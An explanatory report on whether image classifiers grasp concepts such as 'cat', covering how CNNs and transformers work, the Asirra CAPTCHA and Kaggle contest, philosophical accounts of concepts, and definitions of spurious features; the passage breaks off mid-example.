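# Do neural networks understand the concepts they classify, such as cats and dogs?

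## How does a neural network learn to tell a cat from a dog?

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters, which a computer tunes using examples. One of its most common uses is image classification, which means assigning a photograph a label such as "cat" or "dog". Any system that assigns inputs to a fixed set of labels is called a classifier. Good classifiers now make very few mistakes with cats and dogs, but philosophers, psychologists and computer scientists disagree about what this shows about what the networks understand. Some think such a network has acquired something like the concept of a cat, while others think it has only picked up a statistical pattern that goes along with the word. The dispute has since spread to large language models, the networks behind chatbots, which learn to predict text and often take in images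 too.

Both sides of the debate appeal to how these networks work, so this report explains that first. Quanta Magazine's *How Can AI ID a Cat?* explains that no programmer ever isolated the essence of "catness" and wrote it down. Whatever a network has instead comes from its training.

### From pixels to probabilities

A colour photograph of a cat, shrunk to 32 by 32 pixels, is stored as 3,072 numbers, three for each pixel (the brightness of red, green and blue). The simplest kind of network puts these numbers in one long row and connects each of them to every unit in the next layer, which discards the picture's layout. artint.info's *Convolutional Neural Networks*, a textbook chapter, notes that if the pixels of every image were shuffled in the same way, such a network would behave just as before, though no person could recognise anything in the images. The network would also have to learn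 to recognise cats in the bottom left corner separately from cats in the top middle.

A convolutional neural network (CNN) avoids both problems with filters. A filter is a small grid of numbers, or weights, that slides across the image. At each stop the computer multiplies every weight by the pixel value underneath it and adds up the products. 1cademy's *Example of Calculating Two-Dimensional Cross-Correlation for Vertical Edge Detection* works through one stop on a greyscale image, with a patch and a filter like this:

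```
patch          filter
3   0   1      1   0   -1
1   5   8      1   0   -1
2   7   2      1   0   -1
```

The filter adds the values in the left column of the patch and subtracts those in the right column, leaving out the middle, so the result is (3 + 1 + 2) − (1 + 8 + 2) = −5. On a patch of even brightness, the result would be zero. A result far from zero means that brightness changes from left to right, which indicates a vertical edge. The result is positive if the left side is brighter and negative if the right side is. In the cat photograph, results far from zero might appear where the side of a pale ear meets a dark cushion. The filter then moves one pixel along and repeats the calculation, eventually producing a grid of results, called an "activation map", that shows where the edges are.

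Engineers used to design filters like this one by hand, but a CNN learns each filter's weights in training and uses the same weights at every position. Because of this sharing, the network needs far fewer weights. *Image Classification with CNNs*, a set of Stanford lecture slides (Li, Adeli and colleagues, 2025), gives a total of 760 parameters for ten 5-by-5 filters on a small colour image. Each filter has 75 weights, plus one constant that the network adds to each sum. A single unit connected to every number in the 32-by-32 photograph would need 3,072 weights by itself. Sharing also lets a filter for pointed ears work in the top right corner even if every cat in the training photographs sat somewhere else.

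After the filter comes the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged: ReLU(z) = max(0, z). The −5 above becomes 0, whereas the +5 from a mirror-image filter would pass through. Without a step like this, a stack of layers would be equivalent to one big weighted sum, and adding layers would bring no benefit. FastML's *Yesterday a kaggler, today a Kaggle master* gives the numbers for a real cat photograph. Of the first ten values in a late layer of the network, nine were negative and became 0, while the other, 0.6074, stayed the same.

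Pooling then shrinks the map. The usual version, max pooling, divides the map into 2-by-2 blocks and keeps the largest number in each. Li and colleagues give this case:

```
1   1   2   4
5   6   7   8      becomes      6   8
3   2   1   0                   3   4
1   2   3   4
```

If the cat moves its head by a pixel, the largest value often stays inside the same block and the output does not change.

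The next layer runs its own filters over these maps instead of over the pixels, so it can pick up combinations, such as two slanting edges that meet in a point. Each further layer of 3-by-3 filters also adds two pixels to the width and height of the area of the photograph that can affect a single number. Ten layers would cover 21 by 21 pixels, and more with pooling in between. Li and colleagues show that filters in the first layer often pick out edges at various angles and contrasts of colour, while deeper ones, which are harder to picture, tend to correspond to larger structures such as eyes or printed letters. Researchers disagree about whether anything in still deeper layers stands for a whole cat.

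At the end of the network the final layers combine everything into one score per label. Suppose the photograph gets 2.0 for cat and 0.5 for dog. A formula called softmax, which the course notes *Linear Classifier* (2019) set out, turns the scores into probabilities. It raises the number e (about 2.718) to the power of each score and divides each result by the total:

- cat: e^2.0 ≈ 7.39, and 7.39 / (7.39 + 1.65) ≈ 0.82
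- dog: e^0.5 ≈ 1.65, and 1.65 / (7.39 + 1.65) ≈ 0.18

So the network's output is 82% cat and 18% dog. These percentages always add up to 100% across the available labels. Since the only labels here are cat and dog, a picture of a teapot would also be scored as some mixture of the two. Pictures of neither animal do turn up in practice. Four of the contest pictures on which FastML's models disagreed most were placeholders with the words "no photo available".

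### Training, and what it rewards

Before training, the network's parameters are random, and so are its answers. Training needs many labelled photographs and a measure of error, called the loss. The usual loss for a classifier is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the correct label, so confident mistakes produce a large loss. For the photograph above, the loss is −ln 0.82, or about 0.20. If the correct label had been "dog", the loss would have been −ln 0.18, or about 1.71.

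Gradient descent is the method for reducing the loss. For each parameter, the computer calculates whether a slight increase would raise or lower the loss, and by how much, then moves the parameter a small step in the direction that lowers it. It updates all the parameters together, repeats this for one photograph after another, and usually goes through the whole set many times.

Suppose that two detectors feed the cat score, one for pointed ears and one for sofa fabric, and that both output 1.0 for this photograph. The network gave "cat" 0.82 where the right answer was 1, a shortfall of 0.18. Gradient descent raises each detector's weight by the shortfall, times the detector's value, times a small step size. If the step size is 0.1, the weights for pointed ears and sofa fabric both go up by 0.018.

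Now suppose the next photograph shows a floppy-eared dog on a sofa, and the network again gives "cat" 0.82. This time the probability is too high by 0.82, and the weight on sofa fabric falls by 0.082. The weight on pointed ears doesn't change, because that detector outputs zero. Over thousands of photographs, the weight on sofa fabric will settle near zero if dogs lie on sofas as often as cats do. If dogs do so less often, the weight can stay positive, which makes the network more accurate, at least on photographs like these. Nothing in the calculation refers to animals. The training objective rewards any feature that predicts the label, whether it is part of the cat or a "spurious" feature, the researchers' term for one that merely tends to be nearby.

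A low loss on the training photographs is weak evidence that a network can tell cats from dogs, because a big enough network can memorise them. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (Freeborn, 2026) describes a 2017 experiment by Zhang and colleagues in which networks with millions of parameters learned to fit completely random labels without error. The labels followed no pattern, so the networks must have memorised the examples one by one. Researchers therefore hold back some of the labelled photographs, called the test set, and measure accuracy only on those. A network that has only memorised its training photographs will do no better than chance on the test set. The same kinds of network do very well on test sets when the labels are real, so they have learned regularities that carry over to new photographs.

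But the test photographs normally come from the same source as the training photographs. If cats lie on sofas more often than dogs do in the training photographs, they will in the test photographs too, and a network that relies on sofas to identify cats will pass the test.

### Transformers, captions and current systems

CNNs dominated computer vision from about 2012 to 2020. Li and colleagues teach their students that transformers, a design from language processing, have taken over since 2021. A vision transformer cuts the image into square patches, often 16 by 16 pixels, and turns each patch into a list of numbers. Each layer then updates every list with a weighted mixture of all the others, using weights computed from what the patches contain. A transformer can therefore combine information about ears and a tail at opposite ends of a photograph in the first layer, whereas a CNN may need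 many layers of filters to do so. However, a transformer has to learn from data some things that a CNN gets from its design, such as that neighbouring pixels belong together. Training on labels works the same way as for a CNN.

CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, instead replaced fixed labels with text. It was trained on 400 million images from the internet and the text that accompanied them. One network turns each image into a list of numbers, and another does the same for the text. Training moves each image's list closer to the list for its own text and further from the lists for other images' texts. To classify a photograph, a user compares its list with those for "a photo of a cat" and "a photo of a dog" and chooses the closer one. A caption such as "our tabby asleep on the radiator" can carry far more information than a single-word label, but the training objective is of the same type,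 since it rewards whatever helps to match images with their texts.

Most of the general-purpose systems that people now use to analyze photographs are large language models with an image network attached. The image network converts the picture into lists of numbers, which the language model processes together with the user's question. Such a system can answer questions about a cat as well as label it. Plain classifiers are still used for narrower tasks, and much of the experimental research on how machines recognize cats and dogs studies them.

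### Asirra and the Kaggle contest

Cats and dogs became the standard example partly because of a security test. *Asirra*, by Microsoft researchers Elson, Douceur and colleagues (2007), proposed a new CAPTCHA, a puzzle to keep automated programs out of websites. It showed 12 photographs of cats and dogs and asked the user to pick out the cats. The pictures came from a stock of three million belonging to the pet-adoption site Petfinder.com. People solved the puzzle 99.6% of the time in under 30 seconds. The researchers expected computers to have no better than a 1 in 54,000 chance, "barring a major advance in machine vision". (Random guessing would solve a single puzzle once in 4,096 tries, so the figure presumably allows for the extra safeguards they also proposed.) The contest description in Hugging Face's *Dataset Card for Cats Vs. Dogs* mentions an informal poll from around that time, in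 which vision experts thought that even 60% accuracy per photograph would be difficult without a major advance.

The assumption lasted a few months. In *Machine Learning Attacks Against the ASIRRA CAPTCHA*, Golle (2008) classified individual photographs with 82.7% accuracy, enough to get all 12 photographs right 10.3% of the time. Golle compares this with an earlier estimate of 0.2% for machine attacks, about the rate expected from a classifier with 60% accuracy. Golle used support-vector machines rather than a neural network. These are an older statistical method for drawing a boundary between two classes, and Golle trained them on measurements of colour and texture.

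In 2012, *Cats and Dogs*, by Parkhi, Vedaldi and colleagues at Oxford and Hyderabad, went further by modeling the shapes of pets' faces. They classified 92.9% of 24,990 Asirra photographs correctly, which gave them a 42% chance of passing the test in one try. On their own collection of pet photographs, face shape alone gave 94.21% accuracy, while texture alone, taken from the whole picture including the background, gave 82.56%.

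Kaggle, a website that runs data-science competitions, released part of the Asirra collection in September 2013 for a contest that ran until 1 February 2014. *Kaggle Contest Aims to Separate Cats from Dogs* (Lopez, 2013) gives Golle's 82.7% as the accuracy to beat and reports that the top entry had reached 96.7% after about two weeks. The next best had 85.7%, and the gap made people wonder about cheating. Pierre Sermanet won with 98.9%, using a CNN library from a recently finished PhD, according to *Deep Learning Wins Dogs vs Cats competition on Kaggle* (KDnuggets, 2014). A program with that accuracy would pass the 12-photograph test about 88% of the time if its errors were independent. That is below the human rate of 99.6%, but high enough to make the test useless for security.

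The result soon became routine. In *22 Minutes to 2nd Place in a Kaggle Competition*, Rosebrock took a CNN already trained on ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs in a thousand categories, many of them dog breeds. He removed the network's last layers, used the rest to compute 2,048 numbers for each contest photograph, and trained a simple linear classifier on those numbers. Computing the numbers took 23 minutes, and training the classifier took 36 seconds. The classifier was 98.89% accurate on a quarter of the contest's 25,000 training photographs, which Rosebrock had held back for testing. That figure does not come from the official test set.

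### What the accuracy leaves open

An accuracy score measures only how often a classifier is right, and quite different rules can produce the same right answers. Golle's program contained nothing about ears or whiskers, yet it was right more than 80% of the time. Parkhi and colleagues got about the same accuracy from texture, and considerably higher accuracy from faces. Sermanet's 98.9% accuracy shows that the network had found features that correlate with the labels in Petfinder photographs. It does not show which features those were, or whether they would still work on a pencil drawing, a shaved poodle, or a cat in a place where no cat appeared in the training photographs.

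People disagree about whether even a network with good features understands what a cat is. *Advanced neural network techniques*, a chapter of the online course Elements of AI, tells beginners that a network has no concept of a cat in the way a human understands one, but it offers no way to test this. Freeborn grants that a cat classifier is literally a sophisticated curve fitter, since training bends a surface through the space of possible images until cats lie on one side and everything else on the other. But Freeborn also holds that a fitted curve can capture real regularities in the world, and that this may count as some degree of understanding. According to Freeborn, people infer understanding from a network's successes, or a complete lack of it from its failures, but have never agreed on what understanding requires.

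## What would it take to have the concept of a cat?

Philosophers and psychologists have proposed many requirements for having a concept. They mostly had people in mind, and sometimes animals, but the requirements can also be applied to a classifier with the labels "cat" and "dog". A concept of a cat is whatever a thinker uses to sort things as cats and to reason about them as cats. Hardly anyone disputes that the thinker must be able to sort, but there is disagreement about how much reasoning is required, and whether the thinker must also have the right internal workings or the right history.

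### Sorting without reasons

Sorting things into kinds can't be enough for having a concept, since nearly everything does it. As Brandom (2008) points out in *How Analytic Philosophy Has Failed Cognitive Science*, a lump of iron sorts its surroundings into two kinds by rusting in some and not in others, but nobody concludes that iron has a concept of damp.

Brandom's *The Centrality of Sellars's Two-Ply Account of Observation* uses a parrot trained to squawk "That's red" at red things to explain the views of Wilfrid Sellars, a mid-twentieth-century American philosopher. Suppose the parrot squawks in exactly the circumstances in which a person would report something red. Unlike the parrot, the person knows that anything red is coloured, that anything scarlet is red, and that a thing red all over isn't green. The person can also give a reason when asked "How do you know?" and use "it's red"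 as a reason for something else, such as stopping the car. Sellars called this the game of giving and asking for reasons. The parrot can't play it, so on this view it has no concept of red. A listener may learn something from the squawk, as one does from a thermometer, but only the listener makes any inferences.

Another of Brandom's examples is a wand with a light on its handle that goes on whenever the wand points at something "grivey". By experimenting, its owner finds that doorknobs and cats are grivey, while microphones and dogs are not. The owner can now apply the word without mistakes but still has no idea what it means for a thing to be grivey, because nothing follows from a thing's being grivey. In Sellars's terms, ordinary words describe things because they "locate these objects in a space of implications", and a word that doesn't do this is merely a label.

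The two-label classifier looks a lot like the wand. It has one relation that the parrot lacks, since a higher percentage for "cat" means a lower one for "dog". But this comes from the softmax formula, which would have the same effect if an engineer had named the labels "cat" and "pet", even though a cat can be a pet. And the network has no outputs for "animal" or "might scratch", so it can't draw those conclusions from "cat".

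A deep network's layers build up combinations of edges, ears and whiskers, and the network learns to do this from examples. Brandom argues that neither the complexity nor the learning is enough for having a concept. A creature that learns to respond to complicated combinations of small features has learned a compound label, which is still only a label until something follows from applying it.

The consequences can be practical. In Brandom's example, coloured stickers on boxes in an attic become informative once the person clearing it out learns that red means "throw away" and green means "keep". Suppose an engineer connects the classifier to a cat flap, which opens for cats and stays shut for dogs. The label now has a practical consequence, but the system probably still lacks the concept of a cat, because Brandom classes thermostats, which turn on furnaces, among the devices that merely respond.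 Unlike the flap, a person at the door could weigh "it's a cat" against "it's the neighbour's cat, and it steals food" before deciding whether to let it in.

This standard is demanding. Sellars held that grasping a concept is mastering the use of a word, which would mean that babies and all nonhuman animals have no concepts. Brandom sees little point in arguing over the term. He accepts calling reliable labels a kind of concept, as long as people don't then assume the abilities that come with the richer kind. People often make that assumption when they talk loosely about what networks have "learned".

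Räz (2023), in *Methods for identifying emergent concepts in deep neural networks*, sets a lower bar by tying concepts to abilities, without requiring consciousness. Räz also separates a concept's extension (all the things that fall under it) from its meaning. People use their knowledge of what cats are to label photographs, but the network receives only the labelled examples, which are part of the extension. It would have part of the meaning if it represented relations such as that a cat is an animal and usually has four legs and fur. Räz thinks that networks can learn some such relations while learning to classify, and that the choice of labels affects which ones. For instance, horns help a network recognise cows but are not positive evidence for cats or dogs. By the same logic, a classifier with only the labels "cat" and "dog" is unlikely to learn that cats have fur, because dogs have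 fur too, so detecting its mere presence does not lower the loss.

### Concepts as parts of thoughts

Jerry Fodor, a philosopher of mind, thought it was a mistake to tie a concept to the inferences that people draw with it. In the 1998 book *Concepts*, Fodor argued that having one concept never (or hardly ever) requires having any other. What makes a mental symbol mean "cat" is a lawful connection between the symbol and cats, whatever else its owner believes about them. This is better news for the classifier, whose "cat" score does go up when cats appear. But Fodor also set five conditions on anything that counts as a concept, which Stainton and Viger (2000) list in their review of the book:

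- Concepts are mental particulars, meaning items in the mind that act as causes and effects there.
- They are categories, so that things in the world fall under them.
- They are compositional: they combine into thoughts and into larger concepts, which get their content from their parts.
- People learn quite a lot of them.
- They are public, so that two people can have the same one.

The classifier learned its labels, and it can apply them to photographs correctly or incorrectly. Its internal activity causes its answers, but finding out whether any of that activity stands for cats takes further work. The condition that concepts can be shared is easier for a machine to meet than it may look. Fodor wanted to count Aristotle and a modern reader as both having the concept of a dog, and a four-year-old and an adult as both having the concept of a house, despite enormous differences in what they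 know. If he was right, a network isn't disqualified just because it has no information about what cats eat.

Occasional mistakes don't show that someone lacks a concept either. Fodor says that a person who glances at a cat and takes it for a meatloaf has misapplied the concept of a meatloaf, but may still have the concept of a cat. In *Unit Testing for Concepts in Neural Networks*, Lovering and Pavlick (2022) turn several of the conditions into tests for networks. They agree that someone might mistake a cat for a skunk and still have the concept of a cat.

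The classifier falls short on composition, the ability to combine concepts into new thoughts. A person with the concepts "brown" and "cow" can think about brown cows without being taught to. The classifier has no "brown" to combine with its "cat", and even if it did, it couldn't form a thought from the two.

Gareth Evans made a closely related demand in 1982, which philosophers call the Generality Constraint. Anyone who can think that *a* is *F* must be able to think that *a* is *G*, for every property *G* they have a conception of. So a person who can think "this cat is asleep" and "this dog is hungry" can also think "this cat is hungry". If someone could have the thought about the sleeping cat but could never combine "cat" with anything else, it would be hard to see why the thought should have a separate part for cats, because it would be more like a single reaction to sleeping cats. Philosophers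 disagree about how far the recombining has to go, for example whether this person must also be able to think that the cat is a prime number. *The Generality of Particular Thought* rejects a strong version of the constraint and defends a weaker one.

The two-label classifier fails even a weak version of Evans's constraint, because it can't represent a cat as asleep or hungry. Adding labels would not necessarily help. A network trained with the labels "sleeping cat", "sleeping dog" and "eating dog" has no output for an eating cat. If the network instead has one set of outputs for the animal and another for what the animal is doing, it can represent all four combinations, including an eating cat, even if it saw none in training. But Evans offered the constraint as a requirement for thinking, and a system could meet it without thinking.

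Fodor thought concepts were things in the mind. A rival view, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes, is that concepts are abilities. In Ruth Millikan's version, having a concept of cats means being able to recognise the same kind of thing again, whether by its looks, its miaow or what somebody says about it. The point of recognising cats is to use what one already knows about them, as when a child scratched by one cat is careful with the next.

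The classifier does part of this, since it can recognise cats in photographs that differ in pose and lighting. But it can't recognise them by their miaows, and after training it keeps no facts about cats that it could apply to a new photograph. All it carries over from one cat to another is a readiness to give the same label. Millikan adds that knowing what one is thinking about is a matter of degree, and that nobody ever knows it completely. So the classifier may have part of the ability despite its shortcomings.

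### Looking like a cat and being one

A classifier has access only to how things look, but many philosophers think the concept of a cat is about something other than appearance. *Is Semantics Possible?* (Putnam, 1970) attacks the traditional view that the meaning of a word like "lemon" is a list of properties, and that something is a lemon if and only if it has all of them. For cats, a list that includes fur would exclude the hairless sphynx, and a realistic enough toy would satisfy a list of purely visible features.

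Hilary Putnam went further. Suppose scientists discover that all cats are, and always have been, robots controlled from Mars. Putnam thought we should then say that cats had turned out to be robots, not that there had never been any cats. If he is right, the word "cats" picks out the things people have been calling cats, whatever they turn out to be, so even "cats are animals" isn't true just because of what the word means.

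Followers of Saul Kripke hold that cats are necessarily animals, which seems to contradict Putnam's claim that cats might turn out to be robots. *Could Cats Turn Out to Be Robots?* (1990), a doctoral dissertation, explains why the two claims may be compatible. Putnam's "might" can concern what people could find out, while Kripke's necessity concerns what cats could have been, given what they are. But we already know that cats aren't robots, so it is still unclear in what sense they might turn out to be. Both sides agree that something can look like a cat without being one.

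Children learn this too, but it takes time. Frank Keil, a psychologist, told children a story in which a raccoon changes step by step into something just like a skunk. By the end it is black with a white stripe and, according to JoVE's *Categories and Inductive Inferences*, has implanted glands that make it smell like a skunk. Keil then asked the children, who were 5, 7 and 9 years old, what the animal was. Most of the 5-year-olds said it was now a skunk, most of the 9-year-olds said it was still a raccoon, and the 7-year-olds were in between. In a parallel story, a tire was turned into a shoe, and children of all ages tended to accept the change. The older children therefore had no general rule against things changing kind, but they seemed to think that an animal's kind depends on something that surgery on the outside doesn't reach. Even the 5-year-olds mostly refused to believe that a toy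 bird could become a real one.

Some psychologists explain such results with the "theory theory", which holds that a concept is embedded in a small theory about the world, for instance about birth and inheritance. Asplin (1998) used Keil's method with 7-year-olds, 10-year-olds and adults to study how people apply a rule, such as that members of a species have offspring of the same species, to a kind they have never met. Asplin considered this ability a problem for certain connectionist models, which are neural networks that psychologists use to model the mind.

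A photograph of Keil's raccoon would be an unfair test of the classifier. The classifier would presumably respond to the stripe, but so would an adult who saw only the photograph. Unlike the classifier, the adult can hear the story and take the judgement back. The classifier's only evidence is the pixels, and a photograph of a robot with convincing fur might contain exactly the same pixels as a photograph of a cat.

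### The case for similarity

A long-standing opposing view is that categories are mostly a matter of looks, or at least of clusters of observable traits. In the 1970s, Eleanor Rosch and other psychologists found that people treat some members of a category as better examples than others. People consider a robin a better example of a bird than a penguin, for instance, and are quicker to confirm that it is a bird. This suggested that people compare a new animal with a prototype, a summary of the typical member. According to exemplar theories, people instead compare the new animal with particular ones they remember. Neither theory requires anyone to know what makes a cat a cat. A classifier that places a new photograph closer to the cats than to the dogs would be doing something broadly similar, provided that it compares the animals and not the backgrounds.

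*Neural Categories* (Yudkowsky, 2008) shows why such categories are useful, using the example of a factory with two kinds of object. "Bleggs" are mostly blue, furry and egg-shaped, glow in the dark and contain vanadium. "Rubes" are mostly red, smooth and cube-shaped, don't glow and contain palladium. A network could connect every trait to every other, but with *N* traits the number of connections would grow roughly as *N*². Connecting each trait to one central unit takes only about *N* connections. If an object is blue, furry and egg-shaped, the central unit switches on and predicts that the object glows and contains vanadium, before anyone has checked. This design can miss exceptions (for example, if sea-blue objects never glow), but Yudkowsky thinks it works well for telling dogs from cats, since few animals are in between.

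Even this modest network does more than the two-label classifier. Its central unit receives signals from observed traits and sends signals to unobserved ones, which lets the network predict them. The classifier has only the incoming signals, so it can get from ears to "cat" but can't predict anything about claws or kittens.

Children use categories to infer hidden properties some years before most of them insist that the altered raccoon is still a raccoon. Gelman (1988), in *The Development of Induction within Natural Kind and Artifact Categories*, cites studies in which children as young as three and a half based their inferences on category membership. In Gelman's own experiments, preschool and elementary school children learned facts such as "This apple has pectin inside" and then decided whether each fact also applied to other apples, a banana and a stereo.

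Fodor's main complaint about prototypes was that they don't combine. A goldfish is a typical pet fish, but it is neither a typical pet nor a typical fish, so the prototype for "pet fish" can't come from combining the other two. This is a serious problem if concepts must combine to form thoughts. But similarity could still play a part in recognising things, and most people would find it strange to deny that Keil's 5-year-olds had a concept of a raccoon. An interest in hidden natures seems to be part of understanding a concept more fully rather than a minimum requirement for having it.

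### "Does S understand T?"

Some of these requirements concern what a thinker can do, and others concern what goes on inside it or how it came to be that way. Arguments about machines easily mix these up. In *Machine understanding*, Chen, Grimm and colleagues (2026) try to sort the requirements out without taking sides on which is correct. They start by making the question more exact, as "Does S understand T?", where S is a system and T is the target of understanding.

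In "S understands T", S could be CNNs in general, one particular trained network, or a network together with the person who uses it. The choice matters because a classifier together with a vet understands cats very well, because the vet does. T must be specified just as carefully. It might be reasonable to say that the network that won the Kaggle contest understands what cats look like in pet-adoption photographs, but much less reasonable to say that it understands cats.

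Is good performance understanding, or only evidence of it? Chen and colleagues illustrate the question with two programs that predict how far an object falls in a given time. LOOK-UP contains a table of actual measurements and gets 83% of the answers right on a test. EQUATION computes *d* = 0.5 × *g* × *t*², where *g* is the acceleration due to gravity, and gets 76%, because the formula ignores air resistance. Two imaginary researchers agree on every fact about the programs but disagree about which has the deeper understanding. Dr Benchmark chooses LOOK-UP because it scores higher, while Dr Decode chooses EQUATION because its inner workings capture something about why things fall as they do.

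Dr Decode holds a model-based account, on which understanding consists in having the right internal model or other internal properties. This favours EQUATION, which explicitly represents how distance depends on time, over LOOK-UP, which doesn't. Dr Benchmark holds an ability-based account, on which understanding consists in what a system can do. Someone with this view can prefer EQUATION too, by choosing a harder test. If the table has entries only for 1, 2 and 3 seconds, LOOK-UP has no answer for 2.5 seconds, but EQUATION gives 0.5 × 9.8 × 2.5², or about 30.6 metres.

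It isn't obvious whether a cat and dog classifier is more like a look-up table or an equation. The networks that memorised random labels in Zhang's experiment were in effect look-up tables. A classifier that does well on new photographs can't be one, because a look-up table has no entries for photographs it hasn't stored. But that doesn't make the classifier like the equation, which works on new cases because it reflects gravity, the thing that makes objects fall. A classifier that relies on sofa fabric would also work on new photographs from the same website, even though sofa fabric has nothing to do with what makes an animal a cat.

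Both accounts have problems. On a model-based account, someone has to decide which internal properties count and then find them, and Chen and colleagues warn that the methods for doing so can be unreliable. A system might also have a model but fail to use it. If a person's brain encoded Newton's law of gravitation but they regularly misapplied it, we would hesitate to say that they understood it. On an ability-based account, we have to infer a general ability from a limited number of test results. Scores can mislead, especially when the system was designed to maximise them, as in a Kaggle contest, where the whole purpose is to maximise one score.

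In *Why We Care About Understanding*, Queloz and Beckmann (2026) suggest that people care about both because the idea of understanding helps them work out whom to trust. A pilot's passengers want robust competence, the ability to succeed in unfamiliar conditions as well as routine ones, but they have seen at most a small and easy sample of the pilot's work. So people look for signs of a good mental model, which would lead to robust competence. On this view, understanding is the model, and we want it for the skill it brings. This also explains why erratic failures outside familiar conditions count so heavily against understanding. Queloz and Beckmann contrast their position with that of Brandom, who identifies understanding with practical mastery. In Chen and colleagues' terms, then, the parrot's failure is a failure of ability, which we can establish without examining the parrot's internal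 workings.

One can add a requirement about causal history to either account. Chen and colleagues describe a network that takes a picture as input and outputs "class 949". Researchers could work out which features of the image produce this output, or test which pictures get it, but to learn what class 949 is, they would look at the training data. The images in that class were of strawberries, which is what the people who labelled them had in mind.

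A network would learn to tell cats from dogs in the same way if the labels were "0" and "1", so the labels alone don't make its outputs about cats. Its training history might. Suppose two networks have identical parameters, but one was trained on photographs of cats and the other on photographs of robots that look exactly like cats. They would give the same answers through the same computation. If training history helps determine what a network's outputs refer to, the first network's outputs refer to cats and the second's to robots, and only the first could understand anything about cats. But this history alone is little evidence of understanding, since a network that learned to identify cats by the sofas in their photographs would have just as good a connection to real cats. Requiring such a connection is more contentious for systems that have learned about cats only from text.

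Finally, having the concept of a cat might require subjective experience, such as what it feels like to stroke one. There is no widely accepted way to measure such experience.

### Degrees of understanding

Most of these requirements can be met to different degrees. For Chen and colleagues, a model is deeper if it includes more basic principles, and an ability is deeper if it covers a wider range of conditions. Newton's laws, for example, are deeper than Kepler's laws of planetary motion, which follow from them. *The end of radical concept nativism* (2025) similarly treats having a concept as a matter of degree, rejecting Fodor's assumption that a mind either has a concept or lacks it. It measures how fully a mind has a concept by how much information the mind would need to select it, relative to the concept's total information content. A mind that needs only a short hint to select an information-rich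 concept would already have most of it.

A system could also be excellent at one ability associated with concepts and very poor at another. *Toward a Unified Mathematics of Concepts* (2026) distinguishes thirteen operations that researchers associate with concepts, including discriminating a zebra from a horse, learning a new concept, combining concepts, and grounding, which connects them to perception or action. The table applies the main criteria to a classifier that has only the labels "cat" and "dog".

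| Criterion | What it requires | The two-label classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Sorting | Telling cats from dogs | Yes, on photographs like those in its training |
| Reasons | Drawing conclusions from "it's a cat" and defending it | No |
| Recombination | Forming new thoughts, such as "this cat is hungry" | No |
| Tracking | Recognising cats again and using what one knows about them | Recognises them, but has no facts to use |
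| Hidden nature | Separating being a cat from looking like one | No, since it has only pixels |
| Similarity | Grouping animals by typical traits or remembered examples | Possibly, depending on its features |
| Internal model | Representing what cats are like, in a way that guides answers | Depends on what is inside |
| Robust ability | Succeeding when conditions change | Depends on further tests |
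| History | A causal connection to real cats | Yes, through the training photographs |
| Experience | Relevant feelings or sensations | No accepted way to tell |

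## What makes a feature spurious, and how are classifiers caught using one?

Researchers use the term "shortcut" for a decision rule based on spurious features, such as the sofas in photos of cats, because the rule works on the usual test but fails when conditions change. Almost everyone agrees that the sofa is spurious, but there is less agreement about why. A feature that is spurious under one definition can be good evidence under another.

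### Competing definitions

*How to avoid machine learning pitfalls* (2021), a guide for researchers, loosely defines spurious correlations as features that correlate with the label but have "no semantic meaning". The sofa fits this definition, but someone still has to decide which features have meaning.

Statisticians define spuriousness in terms of causes. According to *The Clever Hans Mirage* (2024), a survey of the field, a correlation is spurious if it is a coincidence or if some outside variable produces it. One way to test for causation is to change one thing and see whether the other changes too, but this test doesn't separate spurious features from proper ones. Moving a cat from the sofa to the lawn doesn't turn it into a dog, but neither does folding down its ears, and most people would call pointed ears a proper feature of cats. The causation that matters presumably runs from the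 animal to the feature, since being a cat causes an animal to grow pointed ears. However, being a cat may also help cause a sofa to be in the picture, if owners keep cats indoors more than dogs. A causal definition therefore has to say which causal routes count. It could, for instance, include those that run through the animal's biology but not those that run through its owner's habits.

Another definition avoids the question of causes and asks whether the feature goes on predicting the label. Bell and Wang (2024), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, quote a 2019 paper by Arjovsky and colleagues that requires correlations to be "stable". Write X for an image, f(X) for a feature of it, Y for the correct label, and e and e′ for two environments, such as two websites. The feature is spurious if, for some pair of environments that matter,

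```
P_e(Y | f(X))  ≠  P_e′(Y | f(X))
```

A feature is spurious if the probability of each label, given the feature, differs between two sources of data. For example, the sofa is spurious if cats make up 90% of the animals in one website's sofa photos and 50% in another's.

This condition gives a fair comparison only if the environments have the same mix of animals. Suppose a face detector correctly identifies 85% of cats and 85% of dogs. If there are equal numbers of cats and dogs, an animal it calls a cat has an 85% chance of being one. In a shelter with nine cats for every dog, the chance rises to 98%, although nothing about faces has changed. The result also depends on which environments the researcher has in mind. Bell and Wang point out that no correlation would hold in every possible environment, and that researchers rarely say which ones they mean.

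Some researchers instead call a feature spurious if people wouldn't use it for the same task. Freiesleben (2023), in *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*, distinguishes features that people don't use from spurious ones. A network that sorts sweaters from shoes could use their shape, which defines them, or cues that people also use, such as shoelaces. It could also use a texture that is typical of sweaters but that people ignore. Freiesleben reserves "spurious" for features specific to the dataset, such as a certain colour or background. By this definition, a faint pattern in cat fur that no person notices would not be spurious if it reliably came with being a cat, though it would be under the definition based on what people use.

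Bell and Wang examined 287 machine-learning papers to see which ideas researchers actually rely on. Only 12 of them, or 4%, used a causal definition. The most common complaint, in 126 papers, was that a correlation would not hold on new data. In 104 papers the complaint was that the feature was irrelevant to the task, in 80 that using it could do harm, and in 53 that people would not use it. (Some papers made several of these complaints.)

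Bell and Wang give examples of correlations that are spurious by one definition but not by another. The height of the tides correlates with the brightness of the night because both depend on the phase of the moon. Neither causes the other, so a statistician would call the correlation spurious, yet it is stable enough to help predict tides. In another example, online comments that mention certain minorities are abusive more often than other comments. A filter that relied on this would delete innocent comments, so researchers concerned with harm would reject the correlation however stable it was. Bell and Wang also question judging features by what people would do, since visual perception varies across cultures and many systems are meant to do better than people.

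They conclude that spuriousness depends on what the developer wants. That seems right for choosing a product, but there is less room to choose what counts as spurious when the question is whether a network has the concept of a cat. If the network uses a reliable pattern that people overlook, this shows at most that it recognises cats differently from the way we do. Its success has little to do with cats if it relies on a feature peculiar to one website's photographs.

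### Cats indoors, dogs outdoors

Suppose a training set has equal numbers of cats and dogs, with 90% of the cats photographed indoors and 90% of the dogs outdoors. One possible rule uses only the background, labeling every animal indoors a cat and every animal outdoors a dog. Another uses only the shape of the face and is right 85% of the time, both indoors and outdoors. Their accuracy depends on the test photographs as follows.

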